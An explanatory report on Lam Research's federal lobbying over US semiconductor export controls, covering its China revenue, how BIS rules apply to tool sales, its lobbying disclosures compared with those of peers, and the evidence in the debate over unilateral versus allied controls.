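# Lam Research's lobbying on semiconductor export controls

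## Lam Research, its sales to China and the rules that restrict them

Lam Research, of Fremont, California, makes machines that chip factories use to deposit thin films on silicon wafers and to etch patterns into them. About a third of its revenue comes from factories in China, and the US government restricts those sales. Lam lobbies in Washington over how far the restrictions should go. Its main argument, which it shares with the two other large American toolmakers, Applied Materials and KLA, is that controls must also apply to foreign rivals. Otherwise, the companies argue, a Chinese factory that cannot buy from Lam will buy from a Japanese or Dutch company.

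The US government says it wants to keep China from producing advanced chips for its military and for training and running AI systems. A ban on selling finished AI chips to China would achieve much less if Chinese factories could make their own, so the controls also cover chipmaking machines.

### What the machines do

A factory builds a chip in layers, repeating a small set of processes over sometimes hundreds of steps. Deposition machines add a layer. They plate copper wiring onto the wafer and form many other films by reacting gases at its surface. The most precise version of the gas method, atomic layer deposition, adds only a few layers of atoms at a time. Lithography, the speciality of the Dutch company ASML, then prints a pattern on top. Etching removes the material the pattern leaves exposed, usually with a plasma, an electrically charged gas.

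Makers of memory chips depend heavily on both steps. Manufacturers once made NAND flash, the storage in phones and data centres, denser by shrinking cells on a flat surface. Now they stack the cells. They deposit a tall pile of alternating films and etch very narrow holes through it, and the memory cells form along the walls of those holes. Adding storage requires more films and deeper holes, so it depends more on deposition and etch than on lithography. DRAM, a computer's working memory, holds each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor, and etching creates the capacitor's deep, thin shape. AI processors rely on stacks of DRAM chips called high-bandwidth memory. To connect the chips in a stack, manufacturers etch holes through the silicon and fill them with copper, and Lam sells machines for both jobs.

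Morningstar's company profile, *Lam Research Corp*, ranks Lam first in etch and second in deposition and describes it as more exposed to memory makers. That exposure varies a good deal from quarter to quarter. In the three months to September 2025, memory accounted for 34% of Lam's equipment and upgrade revenue, and foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, for 60%.

Lam Research's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to the US securities regulator, lists its competitors. In deposition, Lam competes mainly with Applied Materials, and in particular techniques with ASM International of the Netherlands and Wonik IPS of South Korea. In etch, it competes with Applied Materials and with Tokyo Electron and Hitachi of Japan. Japan's decisions about exports therefore matter more to Lam's etch business than Dutch ones, even though the Dutch company ASML gets most of the public attention.

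No Chinese company appears in those lists, although Lam warns that state support in China could strengthen domestic makers of equipment and spare parts. The most obvious of these are Naura, which sells both etch and deposition machines, AMEC, known mainly for etch, and Piotech, which specialises in deposition. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated that Chinese toolmakers supplied 9.6% of the equipment that customers in China bought in 2023, and cited a rival estimate of 15%. Nearly all of this Chinese equipment was used to make older generations of chip. Those figures are now three years old, and CSIS found that the Chinese companies were growing quickly with heavy state backing, including $1.3 billion for Naura alone in 2021.

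A toolmaker that loses an order can lose later sales too. A factory spends heavily to test and approve a machine for a production step, and Lam Research says the factory then generally keeps that supplier for the step as long as the machine performs. A rival that wins an order while Lam waits for a licence may therefore keep the business for years.

### How much Lam sells in China

Lam's fiscal year ends in late June, so fiscal 2025 ran from July 2024 to June 2025. "China" in its accounts means factories located there, including foreign-owned ones. The China figures are therefore higher than Lam's sales to Chinese companies, which it does not report separately.

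| Period | China revenue | Share of Lam's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | $4.5 billion | 26% |
| Fiscal 2024 | $6.3 billion | 42% |
| Fiscal 2025 | $6.2 billion | 34% |
| Fiscal 2026 | about $7.9 billion | about 34% |
| Quarter to September 2025 | $2.28 billion | 43% |
| Quarter to December 2025 | $1.86 billion | 35% |
| Quarter to March 2026 | $2.00 billion | 34% |
| Quarter to June 2026 | about $1.75 billion | 26% |
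| Quarter to September 2026 | $2.89 billion | 35% |

The annual shares up to 2025 come from Lam Research's 10-K, and the share for the September 2025 quarter comes from its quarterly filing, *Form 10-Q* (2025). The next three shares come from Lam's December 2025, March 2026 and June 2026 results. The source for the latest quarter is EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026), a news report on Lam's filing. The dollar amounts for December 2025 and March 2026 come from OpenCapital's data page *China — Revenue*, and the annual amounts for fiscal 2023 to 2025 are sums of the quarterly figures on that page. The June 2026 amount is 26% of that quarter's $6.72 billion. The fiscal 2026 amount is the sum of the four quarters, and the share is that sum divided by the year's total of $23.23 billion, which appears in Equibles' *Lam Research Corp · Documents*, an index of the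 company's filings.

China's share of Lam's revenue fell by eight percentage points between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025 because sales elsewhere grew, while revenue from China barely changed. China's share also depends on whether the year is fiscal or calendar. In calendar 2025, which includes the very large September quarter, China brought in about $7.45 billion, or 36% of revenue.

OpenCapital's figures show an earlier fall in Lam's quarterly revenue from China, from $1.53 billion in the three months to September 2022, just before the first broad American controls, to $829 million in the three months to June 2023. A worldwide slump in memory investment hit Lam in the same months, so the controls cannot explain the whole fall. The next quarter, revenue from China doubled to $1.69 billion. CSIS thinks Chinese buying was strong across the industry most likely because factories bought early,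 expecting tighter controls. It cites a Lam executive who in August 2024 described "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers. If that is right, some of the revenue in the table comes from purchases that customers would have made in later years if not for the controls.

In October 2025 Lam expected China to fall below 30% of its revenue, according to the summary at the head of a published *Earnings call transcript* (2025). China's share was below 30% in only one of the next four quarters. In the quarter to September 2026, Lam's China revenue was the highest in any quarter since at least mid-2021. EconoTimes reported that Lam said in its filing for that quarter that licensing rules had already reduced its revenue in China and might reduce it further. Lam might well have sold even more there without the rules, but the revenue figures don't show how much more.

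### How a control applies to a sale

Before Lam ships an etching machine to a memory factory in China, it has to check several conditions. Any one of them can require a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes export control rules.

1. **The item.** BIS keeps a list of controlled goods and technologies. If the machine's specifications match an entry that covers China, Lam needs a licence whoever the buyer is. This is a countrywide control.

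2. **The buyer.** The Entity List names foreign organisations to which controlled goods may not go without a licence. The Commerce Department added SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips (the kind that process data), in December 2020. That listing singled out items "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nanometres and below, which left SMIC more room to seek machines that also serve for older chips.

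3. **The factory's use.** A machine that appears on no list, going to a company that appears on no list, can still need a licence if the factory makes advanced chips. The 2022 rules drew the line at logic chips of 16 or 14 nanometres and below, DRAM of 18 nanometres and below, and NAND with 128 layers or more. Since layer count is largely a matter of deposition and etch, the NAND threshold falls squarely on Lam's products.

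4. **The licence.** BIS then decides. When it introduced the 2022 rules it announced that it would presume against licences for advanced factories under Chinese ownership and would judge foreign-owned ones case by case. Lam warns its investors that licences may come late or not at all.

5. **The people.** American citizens, permanent residents and companies may not support advanced chip production in China without authorisation, even when the goods involved fall outside American export rules. This provision, the "US persons" rule, covers work as well as shipments.

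The foreign direct product rule applies US export controls to certain goods that companies make abroad with American technology, so a toolmaker cannot avoid the controls simply by moving its assembly lines overseas. The rule also affects Lam through its customers. According to Lam, a wafer that a foreign factory makes with its machines may need an American licence if the Chinese technology company Huawei is a party to the deal. A factory that wants Huawei's orders therefore has a reason to prefer machines without American technology. In principle, the US could also apply the rule to Japanese and Dutch machines that contain American technology. That possibility recurs in the later disputes over the December 2024 rules and the MATCH Act, a 2026 bill to press allies to match American controls.

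### Why servicing matters

After buying an etching machine, a chip factory needs a steady supply of spare parts and often the manufacturer's engineers, because plasma wears away the inside of the chamber and a small drift in performance can ruin chips. CSIS found that before October 2022, toolmakers' help in China could include planning the factory, installing the machines and fixing production problems at advanced plants. Industry sources told CSIS that this help sometimes included contract research on advanced manufacturing processes. As of November 2024, American companies could still legally give such help to Chinese factories making older chips.

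Customer support is a large and fairly steady business for Lam. In the September 2025 quarter it brought in $1.78 billion, a third of revenue. That was almost unchanged from a year earlier, while sales of new systems had risen by 48%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lam Research beat estimates but shares sold off after Q1 2027 filing* (2026) gives systems revenue of $5.73 billion out of a total of $8.22 billion for the September 2026 quarter, which implies that support had grown to about $2.5 billion. Besides repairs, the category includes upgrades and a line of new and refurbished machines for less advanced work. Lam's *Form 10-Q* splits revenue by type and by region but never by both together, and what the company earns from servicing machines in China is not public.

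A servicing ban stops a toolmaker from maintaining machines already in place or supplying parts for them. If Chinese factories stocked up on machines before the rules tightened, a ban on new sales would not affect those machines, but a servicing ban could, because they still need parts. How quickly production would suffer depends on how well the factories can maintain their own equipment and on who else makes the parts. Lam already reports competition from independent suppliers of spare parts.

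### The rules of 2022 and 2023

The United States has restricted sales of chipmaking tools to China for decades. According to CSIS, its policy for most of that time was to block the newest equipment and allow older equipment. The first Trump administration tightened the restrictions. In 2019 it persuaded the Dutch government to stop ASML from sending SMIC its most advanced lithography machine, and in 2020 it added SMIC to the Entity List.

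The rules of October 2022 went much further. They controlled exports of some machines to all of China, imposed restrictions based on what a factory makes, and limited the activities of US persons. At first, Japan and the Netherlands had no matching rules. In October 2023 BIS added more types of equipment to the countrywide list and extended the licence requirement to other countries under American arms embargoes, partly to prevent equipment from being rerouted to China.

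Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls between those two dates, after American diplomacy. Japan's took effect in July 2023 and covered 23 types of equipment, including some for etching, deposition and cleaning. The Dutch controls followed in September and covered certain lithography and deposition machines. CSIS considers these controls important because they kept Japanese and Dutch companies from simply supplying what American companies no longer could. It notes, however, that they did not fully align with the American rules.

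The biggest difference was that Japan and the Netherlands controlled listed items and adopted no general test of what the factory makes. A machine just below the listed specifications could therefore go from Japan to an advanced Chinese plant, while the same kind of machine from Lam would need a licence. Neither country adopted an equivalent of the US persons rule. Lam's engineers needed authorisation to work at an advanced Chinese memory factory, while Tokyo Electron, its rival in etch, faced no comparable general restriction on its staff. BIS widened this gap in October 2023, when it exempted Americans who work for companies based in allied countries from parts of the rule.

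## What Lam's federal lobbying disclosures show

Lam had an obvious reason to complain in Washington about the gap between the American and Japanese rules. Federal law requires companies to disclose some of their lobbying, and Lam's lobbyists listed export controls as a subject as early as 2012, ten years before the first broad controls on China. The disclosures show only roughly how much Lam spends on lobbying and do not include its position on any rule or bill.

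### What a company has to report

A company that employs its own lobbyists files a Lobbying Disclosure Act report every quarter, and so does each outside firm it hires. On the standard form, *Lobbying Report* (2026), the company reports its lobbying expenses and the firm reports its income from the client. Both figures are good-faith estimates, rounded to the nearest $10,000. The filer also selects general issue areas, such as trade or taxation. For each one, it describes the specific issues, often with bill numbers, and lists the lobbyists involved and the chambers of Congress and agencies contacted.

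The disclosure form has space for only one dollar amount per quarter. A company that lobbied on subsidies, taxes and export controls does not have to say how it divided the money among them, or whether it wanted a particular bill to pass.

A company's reported lobbying expenses should include what it paid outside firms, so adding those firms' income to the company's figure counts the same money twice. For example, ProPublica's database of lobbying filings lists $50,000 that the lobbying firm Franklin Square Group earned from KLA in the first quarter of 2024. KLA's own report for that quarter should already include that $50,000.

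Comparisons between companies are rough for other reasons too. ProPublica warns that some filers include spending that does not belong in the report, such as lobbying of state governments. Filers can also choose among three accounting methods, two of which use definitions from tax law.

Some activity never appears on the form. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their time for that employer on lobbying over three months. A chief executive who attends two meetings will usually not be listed as a lobbyist. Written comments in an agency's public docket do not count as lobbying contacts either, although they are one of the main ways companies respond to BIS rules.

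### How much Lam has spent

Quiver Quantitative, a company that sells data to investors, lists lobbying reports connected to Lam. The earliest, from February 2001, is a $20,000 report on immigration. The entries since 2020 are as follows.

| Date filed | Amount |
|---|---|
| November 2020 | $10,000 |
| February, May, July and November 2021 | $30,000 each |
| January, April and July 2022 | $75,000 each |
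| November 2022 | $10,000 |
| January 2023 | $60,000 |
| July and October 2023 | $80,000 each |
| January, July and October 2024 | $80,000 each |
| January, April, July and October 2025 | $80,000 each |

Adding these amounts into annual totals for Lam would be a mistake because Quiver does not identify who filed each report. All eight of its entries between July 2012 and April 2014 match the exact dates and amounts of reports that ProPublica attributes to Lam's outside lobbyist at the time. Those amounts were therefore the lobbyist's fees and would not have included anything Lam spent on its own staff. The entries since 2020 could be fees, Lam's own expenses or a mixture of the two.

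The list also has no entries between April 2014 and November 2020, which leaves 2018 and 2019 blank. It has none in April 2023 or April 2024, when first-quarter reports were due, or after October 2025. Lam may have lobbied even where the list has no entry. Reliable annual totals for 2018 to 2025, and a figure for 2026 so far, would have to come from Lam's own quarterly reports.

The four listed reports filed in 2025 total $320,000 and, judging by their dates, cover October 2024 to September 2025. If Quiver has matched them to the right company, Lam spent at least about that much on federal lobbying in those twelve months. The sum could be Lam's total or one firm's share of it.

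The reported amounts rose from $30,000 a quarter in 2021 to $80,000 in 2023. Most of the increase is hard to attribute to the October 2022 rules, because the amounts had already reached $75,000 in January 2022. Quiver may also have switched from one filer's reports to another's, in which case some or all of the increase would come from that switch and not from higher spending.

### How Lam's lobbyists described export controls

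Kenneth Schramko, a Washington lobbyist, registered to lobby for Lam in May 2012. Most of the subjects he planned to lobby on concerned research funding, and "Export Control" came last on the list. His report for the third quarter of 2012 listed "Comprehensive Export Control Reform" alongside free trade agreements. The Obama administration was then overhauling export controls under the name Export Control Reform, so the phrase probably refers to that effort.

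Schramko took Lam's business to a consulting firm the following year. Brick Strategies' *Lobbying Registration* (2013) lists "Export Control Reform" as one of twelve issues, along with visas for skilled workers, science education and the research tax credit. The firm's quarterly reports, as reproduced by ProPublica, were more specific, referring to policy on "dual use technology" (goods with both civilian and military uses) and to the Export Administration Regulations, the rules that BIS enforces.

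The firm reported contacting both chambers of Congress and the Commerce Department about trade issues, including export controls. In the last quarter of 2013, it also reported contacting the Defense Department about export controls. Its fee doubled that quarter, from $30,000 to $60,000, but it was also lobbying on many other subjects, and the report gives no reason for the increase.

Brick Strategies named bills on manufacturing and customs in its filings but none on export controls. That fits the period, when most changes to export controls came from the executive branch rewriting its own rules. The engagement ended in May 2014. Over about two years, Schramko and the firm together reported $250,000 in income from Lam for lobbying on all subjects.

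In Quiver's list, nearly all the reports from November 2020 onwards cover the same five areas: trade, defence, taxation, the federal budget, and science and technology. Immigration, education, manufacturing and patents, which Brick Strategies had registered, no longer appear. Quiver leaves out the part of each report where the filer describes specific issues and bills, so its list cannot show when Lam's lobbyists began to name particular China rules or whether they registered to lobby on the MATCH Act.

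The trade heading is not a reliable substitute, because lobbyists sometimes list export controls under other headings. In 2026, for example, SEMI, a trade association for companies that supply chip factories, listed BIS licensing policy under the federal budget heading, next to the bill that funds the Commerce Department.

### Who lobbies for Lam

The Gallagher Group, a lobbying firm in Alexandria, Virginia, registered Lam as a client effective at the end of August 2020. Lam is also federally registered in its own name, as companies with in-house lobbyists must be.

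Rich Ashooh runs Lam's government affairs worldwide, including its compliance with trade rules. According to a conference biography, SEMICON Korea's *Rich Ashooh*, he was Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration, the official responsible for American controls on dual-use goods, before joining Lam in 2020. He had recently run the system Lam was lobbying about, and he joined in the year the Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List. He would know how BIS weighs a rule and whom to call, which would be as useful for complying with the rules as for trying to change them. His job at Lam includes both.

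Taylor Sholler leads Lam's political advocacy. According to SEMI's biography, *Taylor Sholler, Lam Research*, Sholler is a former congressional staffer who represented SEMI in Washington and then led political engagement for Applied Materials before joining Lam. Lam and Applied Materials compete for orders, but their Washington staff come from a small circle. That may make it easier for the companies to agree on a common argument, though their shared commercial interest would probably lead them to one anyway.

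The disclosure forms cover some of this history, because a firm or company that registers a lobbyist must list any senior executive-branch post or job in Congress the person held in the previous twenty years.

### Applied Materials, KLA and SEMI

Applied Materials publishes a one-page summary of its federal lobbying, with the annual totals that are missing for Lam. The figures come from the campaign finance group OpenSecrets (Applied Materials, 2026).

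| Year | Applied Materials' federal lobbying |
|---|---|
| 2018 | $830,000 |
| 2019 | $830,000 |
| 2020 | $950,000 |
| 2021 | $1,210,000 |
| 2022 | $1,910,000 |
| 2023 | $1,990,000 |
| 2024 | $2,410,000 |
| 2025 | $3,340,000 |

Applied's spending quadrupled in seven years while the United States tightened its controls, but the controls may not be the only cause. Spending rose by $700,000 in 2022, the year of both the first broad controls and the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip factories. In 2023, the first full year under those controls, it rose by only $80,000. The largest increase, $930,000, came in 2025. Legis1, a site that covers lobbying, put Applied's spending for the third quarter of that year at $860,000 and described it as part of an industry campaign focused partly on manufacturing incentives. Applied also lists tax, research, workforce and sustainability among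 the subjects it lobbies on.

Quiver lists $80,000 for Lam in the same quarter, less than a tenth of Applied's figure. If that amount covers only an outside firm's fee, the real gap is smaller, perhaps much smaller.

KLA makes machines that inspect and measure chips during production. KLA (2023) reported $240,000 for the last three months of 2022, the quarter in which BIS issued its first broad controls. The filing describes KLA's trade lobbying only as "Trade policy regarding China", then lists the implementation of the CHIPS and Science Act. KLA listed contacts with the House and Senate on those issues and none with BIS. A year later, the same KLA lobbyist signed a report for $160,000 (U.S. Senate, 2024). KLA's spending fell between these two quarters while Applied's annual total was rising, but two quarters are too few to establish a trend.

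KLA's outside firm, Franklin Square Group, was more precise in early 2024, when it listed the implementation of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law that gives BIS much of its authority. Legis1 found the same subject in KLA's lobbying in 2025, along with China trade policy and incentives for American manufacturing.

SEMI's reports are far more detailed. SEMI (2026) reported $470,000 for the second quarter of 2026, across nine issue areas. Under trade it listed the 2018 law, export licences and possible controls on new technologies, as well as a long list of bills. Seven of the bills refer in their titles to technology controls or to BIS:

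- the MATCH Act
- the Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act
- the BIS Licensing Efficiency Act
- the BIS IT Modernization Act
- the Export Controls Enforcement Act
- the Strengthening Export Controls Compliance Act
- the Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act

SEMI also registered on the Chip Security Act. It wrote "Entirety" next to each bill, meaning it lobbied on the whole text. That word does not show whether SEMI supported or opposed the MATCH Act.

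SEMI reported contacting both chambers of Congress and nine executive branch offices on trade, including BIS, the State Department and the National Security Council. The form groups contacts by issue area, so the filing does not show whether SEMI discussed the MATCH Act with BIS or only another listed topic, such as the renewal of the Export-Import Bank. One of the five lobbyists on trade used to work at BIS, and another was a lawyer for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export control bills.

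SEMI's member page, *Lam Research Corporation*, lists Lam as a member since 1981. SEMI has about 3,000 member companies worldwide, so its filing can't be treated as a statement of Lam's views, or its $470,000 as Lam's money. Lam's dues may pay for some of the lobbying, but SEMI's report does not break down the spending by member or show which members asked for what.

Lam's directors should know more about its lobbying than the disclosures show. In a passage reproduced in a database on corporate lobbying governance, Lam says that in 2022 it gave its board's nominating and governance committee oversight of the company's political activities. The committee reviews Lam's policy and spending at least once a year, along with payments to trade associations and other third parties. The passage gives no amounts.

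## Whether controls should wait for allies: the two cases and the evidence

The toolmakers' arguments appear in comments to BIS, remarks to investors and letters from members of Congress who have talked to the companies, but not in the lobbying reports.

### The toolmakers' case

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Semiconductor Manufacturing IFR* (2024), a response to the October 2023 rules, gives the fullest version of the case for waiting for allies. The association, whose members account for more than 99% of the American chip industry by revenue, accepts that some controls are necessary. It objects to the gap between American and allied rules, which lets foreign companies keep selling and servicing machines that are not on a control list at an advanced Chinese factory. On this view, the American rule changed who supplied the factory but did little to slow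 it down.

The association also argues that when an order moves to Tokyo Electron, an American company loses research money to a competitor, because toolmakers develop new machines with revenue from current ones. It told BIS that foreign rivals invest "every dollar" they gain this way in research and development. That is surely an exaggeration, but a rival would benefit even if it invested only part of the money.

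It also worries about Chinese competitors. It said American limits on servicing were pushing Chinese makers of older chips to replace American machines with Chinese ones, and argued that controls on simpler machines give Chinese toolmakers a market large enough to justify investments they would otherwise not make.

The association asked that all supplier countries adopt the same item list, exceptions, licensing policy, and rules on buyers and uses, and promise not to license a sale that another of them had refused. BIS had already tried a partial fix in its October 2023 rules, under which it would presume in favour of a licence if the applicant showed that a foreign machine did the same job. The association replied that American companies still had to apply and sometimes waited years, while a customer could buy the foreign machine without the application or the wait.

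The Semiconductor Industry Association criticised the first rules as unilateral in *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2023) and was still asking for coordination two years later in *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025). SEMI, another industry association, calls for narrow, multilateral controls in its position statement, *Trade & Export Control*. It argues that when foreign companies sell interchangeable goods, unilateral controls hurt companies operating in the United States and don't keep the goods from the buyers Washington is worried about. Reinsch (2024) similarly argues in a think tank report, *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, that the controls encourage China to build its own tools and buy from third countries.

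The companies have mostly spoken about their own losses. Lim (2025), in *The U.S.'s chipmaking sector is ringing the alarm about Washington's chip war*, quotes Lam's warning that licence requirements had affected its sales in China and that the effect would probably be material. Applied Materials' finance chief estimated that American restrictions had closed off the equivalent of about 10% of the Chinese market in fiscal 2024 and more than twice that in fiscal 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*.

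Two California Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Alex Padilla, relayed KLA's complaint to BIS. They wrote that, according to KLA, Tokyo Electron had taken over the world market for a technology used to inspect for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography (Lofgren and Padilla, 2024). This is a weak example of harm from the controls, because ASML has sold no EUV machines to China in recent years, so KLA can hardly have lost this market by losing Chinese customers. The controls could have contributed only indirectly, for instance by reducing KLA's research budget.

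The letter asked BIS to pause new unilateral controls until it had shown they would not damage American competitiveness. It also said that the companies the two lawmakers had spoken to were not asking to return to the Chinese market.

### The case for acting first

Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, disputes that China can simply buy elsewhere. In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, McGuire (2025) says that companies in the United States and allied countries make all of the world's advanced etch, deposition and inspection tools. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's advanced machines also depend on components that only American companies make. Where no foreign company sells an equivalent, an American control can work without allied help.

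McGuire says the controls have widened the gap between China's most advanced logic chips and the world's best from two generations in 2019 to three. But that must be partly due to the Dutch refusal to export EUV machines, so the wider gap is better evidence that controls can work than that the United States should impose them alone.

CSIS disputes the claim that controls gave China a reason to build its own tools. Under a 2015 roadmap, China already aimed to have domestic companies supply half of the equipment for chips between 90 and 32 nanometres by 2020, and to build its own EUV machines by 2030. In 2019 YMTC, China's largest maker of NAND flash, began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain, and more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on it full time. No significant American control applied to YMTC yet, but it began the campaign because it feared future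 controls after Washington acted against the telecoms company ZTE in 2018. The example therefore also supports the toolmakers' point that American restrictions push Chinese buyers away.

Waiting also gives China time to buy more machines. According to McGuire, China bought 90 of ASML's immersion lithography machines in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. These machines are a generation older than EUV but can still produce advanced chips. Because they are Dutch, a ban on American machines would not have stopped the orders. McGuire proposes applying the foreign direct product rule to companies in allied countries, 33 of which are now exempt, and restoring each country's exemption once it adopts equivalent controls.

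The research firm SemiAnalysis also wants tighter controls, but it accepts part of the toolmakers' argument. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, call a unilateral ban "lose-lose" where a viable foreign competitor exists. Their example is cryogenic etching, which cuts the deep holes in advanced NAND at very low temperatures. Only Lam and Tokyo Electron make the machines, so a ban on Lam alone would give Tokyo Electron the Chinese market. Patel and his colleagues prefer allied controls or, failing that, an American rule covering any machine with American content. They concede that such a rule would anger allies and give foreign companies a reason to design their machines without American parts.

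Nearly everyone in this debate prefers multilateral controls, but they disagree about what to do until allies join. The Semiconductor Industry Association wants BIS to persuade allies quickly, Lofgren and Padilla wanted no new unilateral rules in the meantime, and McGuire would use American law to force allies to join.

### Where $100 million in blocked sales might go

An invented example shows why the facts about substitution matter so much. Suppose a new unilateral control stops American toolmakers from selling $100 million of machines to Chinese factories. The factories might respond in any of these ways:

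| Invented case | Bought from foreign rivals | Bought from Chinese toolmakers | Never replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals step in | $70 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| No good substitute | $10 million | $20 million | $70 million |
| Chinese toolmakers step in | $10 million | $70 million | $20 million |

If rivals step in, the control keeps only $10 million of equipment out of China. Matching controls in Japan and the Netherlands could block up to $70 million more. In that case, waiting for the allies gives up little, so the toolmakers' argument for waiting is strong.

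If there is no good substitute, acting alone immediately blocks $70 million in machine sales, and waiting gives China time to buy the machines. Supporters of early action have this case in mind.

If Chinese toolmakers step in, the companies are right that the control helps their Chinese competitors. But an agreement with Japan and the Netherlands would block only another $10 million, and that money might go to Chinese toolmakers too. This case supports an argument against the control but gives little reason to make it multilateral.

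The split also affects research spending. If every toolmaker spends 12% of its revenue on research, the American companies' research budgets fall by $12 million in all three cases, while their foreign rivals' budgets rise by $8.4 million in the first and $1.2 million in the other two. If chip production moves outside China and the American companies win $50 million of orders from the new factories, their research budgets fall by only $6 million.

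Money is an imperfect measure here because a Chinese machine may perform worse than the American one it replaces. The real split must also vary a good deal from machine to machine.

### Did foreign rivals take the sales?

The best data come from the House Select Committee on the CCP, a bipartisan committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. It published *Selling the Forges of the Future* in October 2025 after an 11-month investigation. The five largest toolmakers gave the committee sales data for fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025, though their fiscal years cover different months. The committee assumed the data were accurate. It converted euros and yen at fixed rates, so currency swings do not distort the trends.

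Chinese customers spent $38 billion on the five companies' products and services in 2024, up 66% from 2022. That was 39% of the companies' worldwide revenue.

The committee then looked at sales to "restricted" firms, meaning those on the Entity List, a Treasury list that limits investment or a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, along with their known affiliates. Only some of these sales required a licence, and the committee did not allege that any were illegal. In 2024 the toolmakers' sales to firms that were already restricted at the time were:

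| Toolmaker | Sales to restricted firms, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Applied Materials, Lam and KLA combined | $786 million |
| Tokyo Electron | $1.23 billion |
| ASML | $2.98 billion |

According to the committee, the three American companies' sales to restricted firms had fallen by 56% since 2022, while Tokyo Electron's and ASML's had more than tripled. But one of the report's endnotes describes the American sales as roughly steady, with growth of 16% over two years. The endnote may mix two definitions of a restricted firm. By either figure, the foreign companies' sales grew far more.

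The tripling overstates how much business moved from American to foreign companies. ASML accounts for most of the foreign total, and its main product is lithography machines, which the three American companies do not make. Restricted firms' share of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's revenue from China rose by only half, so the two companies' total Chinese revenue at least doubled. Much of the increase therefore came from a boom in Chinese buying. The lists of restricted firms also grew. YMTC joined the Entity List in December 2022, so the committee counted sales to YMTC as unrestricted before then and as restricted in 2024.

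Tokyo Electron is the more useful comparison because it competes directly with Lam and Applied. Lofgren and Padilla wrote that Lam had a world monopoly on certain etching machines for memory chips until it had to leave YMTC in late 2022, and that Tokyo Electron then quickly developed a replacement. Lam's finance chief told investors that its NAND customer in China, perhaps its largest customer, was strong in 2022 and "went away in '23". The two accounts are consistent, and they make memory etching the clearest case of a rival taking an American company's business. Neither gives the value of the orders Tokyo Electron won.

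The committee suggests that Lam may have redirected some of its blocked sales to newer Chinese companies that were taking over the work of restricted ones. Lam's revenue from firms already under restrictions fell by about $900 million between fiscal 2023 and 2024. Over the same period, its revenue from all the firms that would be on a restricted list by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. Washington added several of these newer companies to the Entity List in December 2024.

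If so, Chinese buyers got around the controls partly by using new companies, without needing a non-U.S. supplier. The totals for Lam and KLA fit the same pattern. Firms that were restricted by February 2025 accounted for 20% of the two companies' combined worldwide revenue in 2024, almost the same as the 19% for ASML and Tokyo Electron. Applied is not included because it supplied data on a different basis.

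Both sides can use the rise in foreign sales as evidence because it shows a gap between American and allied rules, which each side wants to close in its own way. Toolmakers take it as proof that unilateral controls lose them business while China keeps buying. Supporters of tighter controls use it to argue for bringing foreign companies under the same restrictions. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), for example, promotes the MATCH Act partly by arguing that allied companies are "backfilling" for American ones. Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025) reports that Dean Ball, another witness at the hearing where McGuire testified, called the current arrangement the "worst of both worlds".

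The committee itself recommended equal treatment for American and foreign toolmakers, but under much stricter rules. It wants countrywide controls on every machine that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the size that all advanced factories and many older ones use. If allies refuse to adopt the same controls, it would apply the foreign direct product rule to them. Lam would no longer be at a disadvantage to Tokyo Electron, but both would lose much of their Chinese business.

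### Did the controls speed up Chinese toolmakers?

Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly. Naura's revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was 27.1 billion yuan, more than four times its revenue in all of 2020, according to Tom's Hardware. AMEC's revenue grew by 37% in 2025 to 12.4 billion yuan, and Piotech's nearly doubled in the first nine months of the year to 4.2 billion. Revenue at ACM Research, which is listed in the United States but operates mainly through a Shanghai subsidiary, grew by 15% to $901 million. Profit margins fell at these companies, which one analyst blamed on a price war over business that foreign suppliers used to have.

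Estimates of their market share vary widely because they measure different things:

- The Semiconductor Industry Association cited a market analysis in which local companies won 47% of Chinese foundries' equipment tenders between January and August 2023.
- The House committee put their share of the Chinese market at 14% in 2023, up from 6% in 2020.
- DigiTimes, a Taiwanese trade publication, estimated that Chinese tools made up 35% of the equipment in use at Chinese factories in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier.

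These figures cannot be joined into one trend, but they leave little doubt that the Chinese share is rising.

It is harder to say how much of the growth the controls caused. CSIS collected research spending figures for the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers and found very fast growth before and after the controls, though somewhat slower since 2021. It concludes that the controls made Chinese officials and companies more eager to replace foreign tools, but that this eagerness doesn't prove faster progress. The controls also cut Chinese toolmakers off from American components and expertise. Another explanation CSIS offers for the slower growth is that Chinese factories were stockpiling foreign machines and temporarily needed fewer domestic ones.

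The CSIS data leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which do not publish such figures, and end before the large gains of 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing now unofficially requires chipmakers to use at least 50% domestic equipment when they add capacity. Such a rule could raise Chinese toolmakers' sales with or without American controls, although fear of losing foreign supplies is an obvious motive for the rule.

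Continued sales can help Chinese toolmakers too. Patel and colleagues say that Chinese factories often install a domestic machine beside a foreign one, run the same experiments on both, and use the foreign machine's results to improve the domestic one. *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, accepts that controls have intensified China's efforts but says that Chinese engineers also learn from the sale and servicing of foreign equipment. Neither source measures how much they learn.

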